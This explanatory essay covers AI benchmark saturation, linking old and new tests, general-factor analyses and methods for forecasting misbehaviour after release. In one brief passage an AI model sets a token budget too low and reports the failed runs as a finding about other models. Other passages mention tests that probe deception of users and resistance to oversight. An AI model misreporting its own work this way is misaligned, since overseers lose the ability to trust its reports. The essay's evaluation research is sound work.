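The high figure for young benchmarks seems more important than the gap. If more than two in five benchmarks saturate within two years, evaluators have little time to learn what a score means before they have to replace the test. But the study measured each leaderboard only once, so it can't show whether benchmarks now saturate faster than they used to. To find out, someone would have to recompute the index for the same benchmarks every few months and record when each one saturated.

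In a statistical model that considered all the properties together, age and number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for S includes the number of questions. If the top scores stay at 92% and 90%, S is 0.98 for a test with 100 questions, 0.93 with 1,000, 0.78 with 10,000 and 0.46 with 100,000. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, so the advice to use more questions is sound, but it follows from the formula without any benchmark data. To learn whether large tests last longer in practice, researchers would need a measure that does not include size, such as the time until the top five models come within two points of each other.

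Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that public benchmarks saturate faster than those with secret questions, and rejected that hypothesis. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study can't rule out even a large benefit from secrecy. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Secrecy is also meant to keep questions out of training data, and it can succeed at that even if the test still saturates.

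Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than those written by paid crowds. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older, but the difference remained when they compared benchmarks of similar ages. They name ARC-AGI, a set of visual-style puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that stayed unsaturated for a long time. Expert-written benchmarks might last longer because their questions are better, or only because they are harder. BIG-Bench Hard's makers chose its tasks because earlier models had failed them, which gave it an advantage that has little to do with who wrote the questions.

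Other supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended questions saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks in several languages seemed to last longer, but they were on average 16 months younger than the English-only ones, which may explain the difference. LiveBench had one of the highest saturation values in the study, even though it regularly gets new questions to avoid leaks.

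### Why an unsolved test may be a bad one

Models can fail a test because it is hard or because it is broken. The saturation index doesn't distinguish between these, so low saturation doesn't by itself show that a test is good.

In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and hidden tests check whether each fix works. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models often fail have faulty tests that reject working fixes. Some of these tests are too narrow, for instance accepting only one way of writing the fix, and others check for things the task never mentioned. OpenAI also reported that scores increasingly depended on how much of the software the models had seen in training.

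Together, these faults can make scores very misleading. If a benchmark has 500 repair tasks and the tests for 60 of them reject correct work, a model that fixes everything in its own way scores 88%. Once several models reach that level, progress appears to have stopped, although they can already do every repair. If a model that has memorised the original programmers' repairs then scores 95%, the benchmark separates models again and S falls, but the difference in scores comes from memorisation.

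Noise can have a similar effect. An erratic judge model spreads out the scores of equally good models, which widens the gap at the top and makes a benchmark look less saturated. A benchmark maker could therefore lower S by grading more carelessly.

A high saturation index is just as ambiguous. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, where scores cluster near the benchmark's ceiling, from stagnation, where they cluster well below it. Their index doesn't make this distinction because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. The leading models on LiveBench were almost level at about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model arrives.

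A valid benchmark has done its job once models solve it. CORE-Bench ended this way, but only after people had read the remaining failures. When scores on a benchmark stop rising, people can read the remaining failures to find out why. The share of cases in which someone has done this and found the reason may be a better indicator than the number of saturated benchmarks. It could rise or fall, and it would be hard to increase without doing useful work.

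### Linking an old test to a new one

When a test is solved, it has to be replaced, and scores on the new test are hard to compare with the old ones unless someone links the two tests. Exam boards have this problem every year. If pupils averaged 60% last year and 70% this year on a new exam, either the pupils improved or the exam was easier.

One solution is to put some of the same questions in both papers. If both years' pupils average 75% on the shared questions, the two groups are about equally able, so the new paper must be easier, by about ten points for pupils of this level. The other solution is to have one group of pupils sit both papers. Psychometricians reserve the word "equating" for the strictest kind of link, in which the papers measure the same thing equally well and no pupil would gain or lose by taking one instead of the other.

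AI evaluators can use both methods. Models have one advantage over pupils, which is that they don't learn from the first test or get tired before the second. But companies withdraw old models, and shared questions can leak into training data. If newer models have memorised the shared questions, they look more able than they are, and the new test looks harder than it is.

Costa describes a simple link through shared models with this equation:

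g(new score) = a + b × g(old score) + error

The function g puts the scores on a suitable scale, such as a logarithmic one. If b is 1, the new test shifts every model's score by the same amount on that scale, and evaluators can correct for this by adding a constant. If b is more than 1, the new test stretches the differences between models, so a trend looks steeper even though the models are the same.

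### METR's change of version

The best-documented link is between two versions of METR's time horizon, which measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs the model several times on every task and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model may need much less time to do them.

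METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the test in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It published estimates on both versions for seven models:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
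| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizon estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so the new version stretched the scale. Costa linked the two versions on a logarithmic scale through seven shared models and found a slope of b = 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model whose horizon is twice another's on the old version has a horizon about 2.3 times as long on the new one. The January estimates in the table give a slightly higher slope, about 1.26. METR corrected its estimates in March, which may explain the difference.

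This changes the apparent speed of recent AI progress. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on version 1.0 and every 131 days on version 1.1, equivalent to growing 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year. The two trends come from slightly different sets of models, but the table shows the same stretching in models tested on both versions. The effect disappears over a longer period. When METR combined the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new scores for later models, the doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days, the same as with the old scores throughout.

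METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set better overall, and enough so to justify a small change in what the tasks measure. That seems reasonable, and METR published enough for others to see the effect of the change.

METR switched its harness from its own software to Inspect at the same time, so it checked how much that mattered. On the old tasks, two of five models did significantly better with the old harness. On the new tasks, the three models it tried had nearly the same horizons with both. METR concluded that most of the change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. Few benchmark makers separate the causes of a change like this.

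The new doubling time is within the old version's margin of error, but that doesn't settle whether the two results are consistent. METR points out that its margins show how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share 155 tasks. Their results should therefore be closer than the margins suggest.

### How many shared models a link needs

Seven shared models are too few for a precise link. Costa calculated that with seven, an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if it is about 25% or more. METR would need 31 shared models for the same chance of detecting a 10% stretch. A similar calculation for another pair of benchmarks gave 23. These estimates assume that the new models' scores would be as noisy and as spread out as the existing ones. Fewer models could be enough if they were chosen to cover the whole range of scores.

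METR had estimated horizons for 33 models on version 1.0, so 31 would be nearly all of them, but it re-estimated only 14. It says it left out the rest because some were no longer public, others would have needed large changes to the harness, and others had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend. Evaluating each model also takes METR at least one to two weeks, because people have to set it up, repair broken runs and check for cheating.

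The other pair in Costa's calculation was MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options per question and more emphasis on reasoning. Six models had scores on both. Whether MMLU-Pro stretches the scale depends on how one writes the scores:

| Scale | b |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit | 1.043 |
| Plain percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm | 1.984 |

The logit of a score p is log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, a percentage point counts for more near 0% or 100%, so going from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large a step as going from 50% to 55%. The probit scale is similar. On both scales, MMLU-Pro appears to shift all the models' scores by roughly the same amount, while in plain percentages it increases their spread by almost a third.

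Scales such as the logit are natural for scores that can't exceed 100%, but Costa notes that this doesn't make any one of them uniquely right. Claims that models improved "twice as fast" on one test as on another are therefore meaningless unless they come with a reason for choosing the scale. The logit slope is near 1, but its 95% interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so it doesn't prove a simple shift. MMLU-Pro also requires somewhat different abilities, so even a perfect straight line would not show that the two tests measure the same thing.

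### When a time horizon runs out of tasks

A time horizon has no maximum like 100%, so saturation is less obvious. It appears as a widening margin of error, especially on the upper side, because the test has too few tasks that the best models fail. On version 1.0, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. The longer tasks in version 1.1 reduced this to 2.3 times. Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for this model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was more than five times the estimate, a wider margin than Opus 4.5 had before the longer tasks were added.

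In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours (about two working days) were unreliable with version 1.1 of its test, even though the test includes some longer tasks.

The analyst's choices also matter more near the ceiling. In a post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it in March reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models, so the slope of the trend changed without any new runs.

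On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and that some are more open-ended. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

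*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. The new tasks have therefore extended the range well beyond the old 16-hour limit. The doubling time is shorter than the 4.3 months that version 1.1 gave for models since 2023, but both the tasks and the models have changed since then. The previous change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time by a fifth. Working out how much of the latest difference reflects faster progress requires scores from models tested on both versions.

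### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal

Even within one version, a doubling may be easier at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

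The result affects how people should interpret the straight line on METR's chart. A burst of growth while models pass through the easy stretch may reflect the tasks more than a sudden improvement in AI. Growth by the same multiple later, when each step is harder, could reflect faster progress than the chart shows.

The human times are uncertain too. METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a consistent error as large as the difference between individual people could change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast they double.

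The trend is thus more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model, much as the rankings on ImageNet held even though the accuracies fell. Errors that grow with task length could still distort it. For example, ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, which he could not test, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The times recorded for long tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and the trend would look slower than it is.

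### Joining many benchmarks at once

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes linking much further. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, so that it can compare models that never took the same test. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply the benchmark separates models close to that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and k that best reproduce all the known scores.

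A small example shows how the joining works. Suppose k is 1 for both of two benchmarks, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| B | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model B's 95% on the easy benchmark gives it a capability of about 3. It scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark must have a difficulty of 3. Model C scores 73% there, which puts it one unit above model B, at 4. It is therefore three units ahead of model A, although the two have not been compared directly on any test.

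The comparison depends on model B. If it had scored 97% on the easy benchmark instead of 95%, its capability would be about 3.5, and so would the difficulty of the hard benchmark. Model C would move up by half a unit without answering any question differently. Scores near the ceiling therefore link benchmarks poorly, and a few wrong answers in the official key can shift every estimate higher on the scale. Epoch has many more models and benchmarks, so single errors matter less, but errors that affect a whole group of benchmarks do not average out.

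The index's largest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. This is reasonable only to the extent that a general factor accounts for the differences between models. If one model is better at mathematics and another at programming, their ranking depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes.

The calculation also assumes that a benchmark stays equally difficult. When questions leak into training data, they become easier for later models, and the calculation counts this as higher capability. Better harnesses have the same effect. A curve that rises to 100% doesn't allow for broken tasks either, so it would underestimate strong models on a benchmark like the imaginary one whose true maximum is 88%. Companies also choose which results to publish, and they may leave out those that would lower their models' positions.

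The index's units, like the marks on an early thermometer, get their meaning only from the assumed relationship between what people observe and what they want to measure. A different curve could fit the same scores about as well but change the size of the gaps on the index, so a sudden bend in the index might come from the shape of the curve, especially where few benchmarks overlap.

Costa considers this kind of statistical linking a better foundation than simply joining old leaderboards to new ones, but warns that the results can be unstable when there are few models or when many of them are closely related. Exam boards can calibrate a test with thousands of pupils, whereas AI evaluators have perhaps a few dozen leading models, many of which are successive versions from the same few companies.

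A high place on the index doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which lead the index. The index is useful for tracking broad progress over years, as individual benchmarks come and go, but anyone choosing a model for a certain kind of work still has to try it on that work.

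### Models that everyone keeps

Costa proposes fixing weak links by having evaluators run the same panel of models on every new version of a benchmark. Downloadable models are the obvious choice because no company can withdraw them. METR measured several, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on version 1.0 of its time-horizon benchmark. But in August 2026, when Costa's record used version 1.1, none of the 35 downloadable models in the record had a METR time horizon.

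The panel would need regular additions. A model that solves nearly everything on the old test, or almost nothing on the new one, gives little information about how the two scales relate. GPT-4, with a time horizon of under four minutes, can't help calibrate tasks that take a week. Only models with middling scores on both tests help much, and when AI improves quickly there may be very few of these by the time the old test has saturated. Evaluators would get a much better link if they introduced the replacement a year early, while the old test could still distinguish the best models.

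## Whether a new benchmark adds information

Researchers introduce new benchmarks because the old ones have saturated or because they think the old ones miss something important. The second reason is easy to give for almost any test, but it can be checked. If people could have predicted a new benchmark's results from existing scores, the benchmark adds no information.

### Predicting well and adding nothing

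Suppose that four models have taken an existing test, and that a company has recorded what share of each model's work its clients accepted. Researchers then propose two new tests, X and Y:

| Model | Existing test | Test X | Test Y | Work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 70% | 65% |
| D | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. It is 1 if, plotted against each other, they form a rising straight line, −1 if they form a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Test X correlates with accepted work at 0.76, so its makers could truthfully advertise that it predicts performance in real jobs. But every model scores exactly ten points lower on X than on the existing test, so the existing test has the same correlation. The best straight-line prediction of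 accepted work from the existing test is wrong by 6 points on average, and adding X leaves the error at 6.

Test Y correlates with the existing test at only 0.32. The average of Y and the existing test exactly equals the share of accepted work, so adding Y cuts the error to zero. Unlike X, Y has incremental validity.

A low correlation with existing tests doesn't by itself show that a benchmark adds information, because random scores would probably correlate weakly with everything too. To tell new information from noise, researchers have to show that the new scores help predict something else. Few benchmarks come with a record of accepted work, so researchers mostly compare benchmarks with one another, which is weaker evidence.

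### The general factor

When many tests correlate, statisticians often explain it by a factor, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that affects all the scores. In the simplest version:

score = λ × g + rest

A model's score on a benchmark is λg plus a remainder peculiar to that benchmark, where g is the model's position on the general factor and λ, the loading, is how strongly the benchmark depends on g. Scores and g are measured in standard deviations. If two benchmarks have only g in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 correlate at 0.81, and g accounts for 81% of the variance in each. The other 19% contains any new information, along with luck and grading errors.

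The psychologist Charles Spearman found a general factor in people's mental test scores in 1904, and AI researchers keep finding one in benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a 2024 study of 591 models in which the average correlation between twelve tests was 0.73. The average was 0.79 in Zhu's own data from July 2026.

A correlation between benchmarks also depends on which models are in the sample, so those two figures don't show that benchmarks are becoming more redundant. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 across a broad group of models, they would correlate at only about 0.48 among models whose general ability varies half as much, such as the leading models of one season. So a benchmark can look nearly redundant on a long leaderboard and still help a buyer choose between the top few models.

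### Do tests of paid work measure something different?

Leaderboards now include economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work. Zhu wanted to know whether these measure anything that other tests do not, and took the data from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same harness. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic:

- GDPval, which compares models' work on professional tasks head to head
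- Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of jobs that a model does by typing commands
- τ³-Banking, which tests banking procedures with several steps
- τ²-Bench, in which a model uses tools to help customers

The other eight cover subjects such as science, physics, programming and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve. A configuration is a model at one effort setting, so the same model can appear more than once.

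Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data, though only 59 minutes before, according to the computer's file record:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 |
| Removing the effect of date shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points |
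| The economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis retains such a factor | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | 95% interval above zero | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) |

Common variance is the variation that the benchmarks share, and R² is the proportion of variation that a predictor explains. The third hypothesis narrowly failed, but its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data leave the answer very uncertain.

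Parallel analysis is a way to decide how many factors are real by comparing the data with a table of random numbers of the same size. Each dimension of the data has an eigenvalue, the amount of variation it accounts for, and with twelve benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to 12. The first was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random numbers seldom exceed, but the second was 0.91, well below its random threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. Zhu also kept only one after removing the effect of release date.

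The 74.5% comes from a version with three factors, because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition. In that version, after the date adjustment, all four economic benchmarks load mainly on the same factor, but so does a test of general knowledge that penalises made-up answers. Its loading is 0.69, higher than those of τ³-Banking (0.54) and τ²-Bench (0.50), so calling this an economic factor would be hard to justify.

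### Predicting a hidden benchmark

Zhu's other test of the economic benchmarks was predictive:

1. Hide the scores on one economic benchmark.
2. Summarise the other eleven benchmarks, either as one average or as three factor scores.
3. Use four fifths of the configurations to find a formula that predicts the hidden scores from the summary.
4. Apply the formula to the remaining fifth, and repeat until every configuration has had its score predicted.

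The typical error was 0.474 standard deviations with the single average and 0.433 with three factors. The reported gain of 0.037 is the difference between the squared errors. The average was already a good summary, explaining 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and the three factors raised this only slightly, to 81%. Predictions improved clearly for three of the four benchmarks, but for τ²-Bench the interval for the gain included zero.

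These results come from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum and keeps the weights from growing too large. A similar linear method gave a gain of 0.036. But the three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks with two methods based on decision trees, which sort the configurations into groups and predict an average for each group. Overall, they did worse by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other.

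A good reason to prefer the linear methods is that they predicted better with either summary. Trees need many examples, and splitting 96 configurations on three factors leaves few in each group. But the plan did not specify which method would be decisive, and the losses with trees are about five times as large as the gain with linear methods. The gain is evidence for predictions made with a weighted sum of factors, and it might disappear under a more flexible method with more data.

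It is also odd that the first factor alone explained only 11% of the variation in economic scores, although it is supposed to capture most of what the benchmarks have in common. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine this factor's direction. The benchmarks clearly do share a general dimension, since the simple average predicts well, but the 74.5% figure may not describe that dimension very accurately.

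### Why the two tests disagree

If one model scores 90% in mathematics and 70% in programming, and another scores 70% and 90%, both average 80%. A formula that uses only the average predicts the same result for both on a new programming test, while one that uses both scores can predict that the second model will do better. If such differences are common but small, accounting for them improves predictions a little, even though parallel analysis would not count them as a separate dimension.

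Zhu also attributes the disagreement to the sample, which was small for the structural test but large enough for the predictive one. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because adding models would lower the random threshold for the second eigenvalue only towards 1, and the eigenvalue is 0.91. A value below 1 means that the second dimension accounts for less variation than a single benchmark does.

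The predictive result shows that the other benchmarks contain more information than their average captures, but it doesn't prove that economic benchmarks are worth having. The same summary also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more (0.048 on average), so the gain isn't specific to economic tests. The better the existing benchmarks predict a new one, the less anyone learns by running it. The best formula for GDPval explained 88% of its variation, which leaves at most 12% for new information and noise together.

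Some of that remainder may be useful. A version of Grok 4.3 that answers without extended reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than the formula predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored well below the formula's prediction. If those differences were not luck, they would have mattered to someone choosing between the two models. Zhu says one would have to hide all four economic benchmarks at once, or compare them with an outcome outside the leaderboard, to find out whether they add information.

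Zhu recommends that benchmark makers run both tests and publish the results. According to Zhu, a new benchmark that passes both adds a construct, one that passes only the predictive test shares finer structure with the others, and one that passes neither is measuring general progress again. The last conclusion does not follow, because a benchmark with random scores would also fail both tests, and so might one that measures a new ability that existing benchmarks could not predict. Zhu acknowledges that a benchmark for a new ability needs to be checked against an external outcome.

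### How much of the factor is size or age

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, benchmarks may correlate because newer models tend to be better at everything, even if the abilities they measure have little to do with each other. This is why Zhu removed the effect of release date.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did the same with model size, using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each task's scores from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and kept only the part of the scores that size did not explain. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the overlap between tasks, but much of it remains.

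Kearns argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance in his ordinary factor model and 41% in his preferred model, which includes size. But the preferred model also puts the scores on a logit scale, and when Kearns made only that change, the largest factor again accounted for 41%. The drop therefore came from the change of scale, and including size made almost no difference.

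The same change of scale had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, where it raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Keeping only one configuration of each model raised it to 90.2%. The number of factors is just as unstable. Kearns's parallel analysis supported five factors and Zhu's supported one, and Zhu cites other studies that found three and eight. If a report next year found that the general factor's share had fallen to 60%, it would be hard to tell whether benchmarks had become more varied or the analyst had made different choices. The error in predicting a hidden benchmark is a better figure to track because its meaning is clear, but analysts would have to fix the method and the range of models in advance.

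### Do safety benchmarks measure more than ability?

Redundancy does more harm in safety testing than elsewhere, because if a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, every stronger model will look safer. Richard Ren and colleagues named this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They estimated the general capability of dozens of models from ordinary benchmarks and found that it correlated highly with scores on many safety benchmarks. Those models are several generations old, so the correlations may have changed, but the method is still a sensible first check on any new safety test.

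A correlation for a whole benchmark can hide differences between its questions. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute released in September 2026, therefore works question by question. It uses results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. The method is a version of item response theory, which test makers use to study exam questions. With two abilities, the usual formula is:

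chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))

θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, d is the question's difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the question depends on each ability. Suppose a₁ is 0.3 for safety and a₂ is 1.5 for reasoning, and a model has a 50% chance of success. An extra unit of safety raises its chance to 57%, while an extra unit of reasoning raises it to 82%. Such a question mostly tests reasoning, whatever the benchmark's name.

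Ai2 did not tell the program which benchmarks were about safety. It still found two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning, and found them again when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. Benchmarks of harmful requests mostly followed the safety dimension, so they do measure something that reasoning tests miss. Others were less straightforward:

- BBQ tests for social bias, but its scores followed reasoning much more than safety. Its questions require a model to keep track of who is who in a short story, so a low score may partly reflect confusion.
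- WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, and a model does well by refusing or failing to answer. Its scores also followed reasoning more than safety, but in the opposite direction, with stronger models doing worse. A strong negative correlation makes a benchmark just as predictable as a strong positive one.
- WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. The harmful requests were more closely related to safety, and the harmless ones to reasoning, so the average score blends the two.
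- HarmBench's questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, had much less to do with safety than its other questions.

Ai2 interprets the first dimension as safety. All ten safety benchmarks came from Ai2's own test suite, which has many harmful requests, so the dimension may largely reflect how reliably models refuse them. A different suite might have produced a different dimension. If scores on several benchmarks of harmful requests all track the same dimension, each benchmark may add little information to the others, even though they all add some to tests of reasoning.

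### Two safety rankings that nearly match

Another way to look for redundancy is to compare two safety tests that work very differently. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares a test based on ordinary conversations with Petri, a tool from Anthropic. Petri generates long artificial conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or resisting oversight.

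The ordinary conversations came from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who published the study on OpenAI's alignment blog, had 15 models from four companies write new replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They then used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They also used WildChat to predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real use. Most WildChat conversations are mundane. In the study's larger WildChat sample, about two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

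Eleven of the models also had Petri scores, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order, and moving one model by two places would make the rankings identical.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and are unsure which is right. Everyday chats may reveal a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how models act when the stakes are high. If so, a cheap test can replace an expensive one for ranking models. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making up facts or refusing the wrong requests, in which case neither ranking would provide much information about rare and serious misbehaviour.

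One way to find out would be to rank the models again using only Petri's most serious failures. If that ranking still matched the one from everyday chats, the first explanation would be much more plausible.

Release date could also produce this agreement. In both sets of results, newer models tended to be better aligned, so the rankings could match closely even if the tests had nothing else in common. Unlike Zhu, Sheahan and Carroll did not remove the effect of date, and with 11 models it would be hard to do so precisely.

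The data have weaknesses as well. Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri scores from a published chart and had to infer the names of unlabelled models from their release dates. They point out that the judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models. Regrading with o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

A test can be worth running even if its rankings add nothing new, because incremental validity depends on what the test is for. A developer who wants to fix a model needs to know what it did wrong, and Petri's conversations could uncover failures that never occur in a short chat.

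### What one index leaves out

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the general factor to practical use, but its overall scores can hide differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software benchmarks alone. The software score is therefore a better guide for anyone choosing a model for programming. Epoch AI (2025) had already discussed a second factor behind benchmark scores, which it called "Claudiness".

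Epoch has also compared models on its own work, which is closer to the external outcome that Zhu's study lacked. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. A model's score is the share of those standards it met, and 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

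Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% in that round. They stress that a score of 65% still means the task failed, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Few benchmarks would detect a mistake like that, because noticing it requires someone who understands the experiment.

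The two models were also close on the index, so the hand grading added little to their ranking. But it helped show whether their work was good enough to use, which nobody could tell from an index score of 166. The newer models Hong tested in November, including the two leaders of the index, still fell short of that standard.

The tie at 65% is uncertain because there are only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. One model could then be ten points better at Epoch's work and still tie by chance.

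The choice of tasks matters too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they consider it bad at software engineering. Their tasks come from fields such as chip design, law and trading, while Epoch's come from a research organisation. A model could do well on one set and badly on the other, so "real work" may be too broad to be a single construct.

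To measure how much its hand grading adds in general, Epoch would have to grade many more than six models and check whether the grades predict something else, such as how much of each model's work Epoch's staff end up using. The tasks may change before Epoch can do this. It has already dropped one, a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

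## Whether tests before release predict behaviour after release

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how it will behave with its users. Settling this requires waiting until after release and comparing what the model does with what the tests led people to expect. Further tests before release can add to the existing scores, but they cannot settle the question.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes a way for evaluators to practise predicting behaviour after release. They would see the results of one set of tests, predict the results of a second set that they had not run, and receive a score for their predictions. Chan reasoned that people who can't predict the results of another test probably can't predict behaviour in the real world either. OpenAI has since tried the harder task of predicting how often its models misbehave in real conversations.

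### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method is called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
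4. Have a judge model count each known kind of misbehaviour, and record the rates as forecasts. The judge's instructions stay fixed from then on.
5. After the release, have the same judge count misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model, and compare.

If the judge finds harassment in 40 of 100,000 new replies, the forecast is 40 per 100,000. A typical safety test can't be used this way because its prompts are deliberately difficult. A model that fails 20% of them will fail a far smaller share of ordinary prompts, and the test doesn't show how much smaller.

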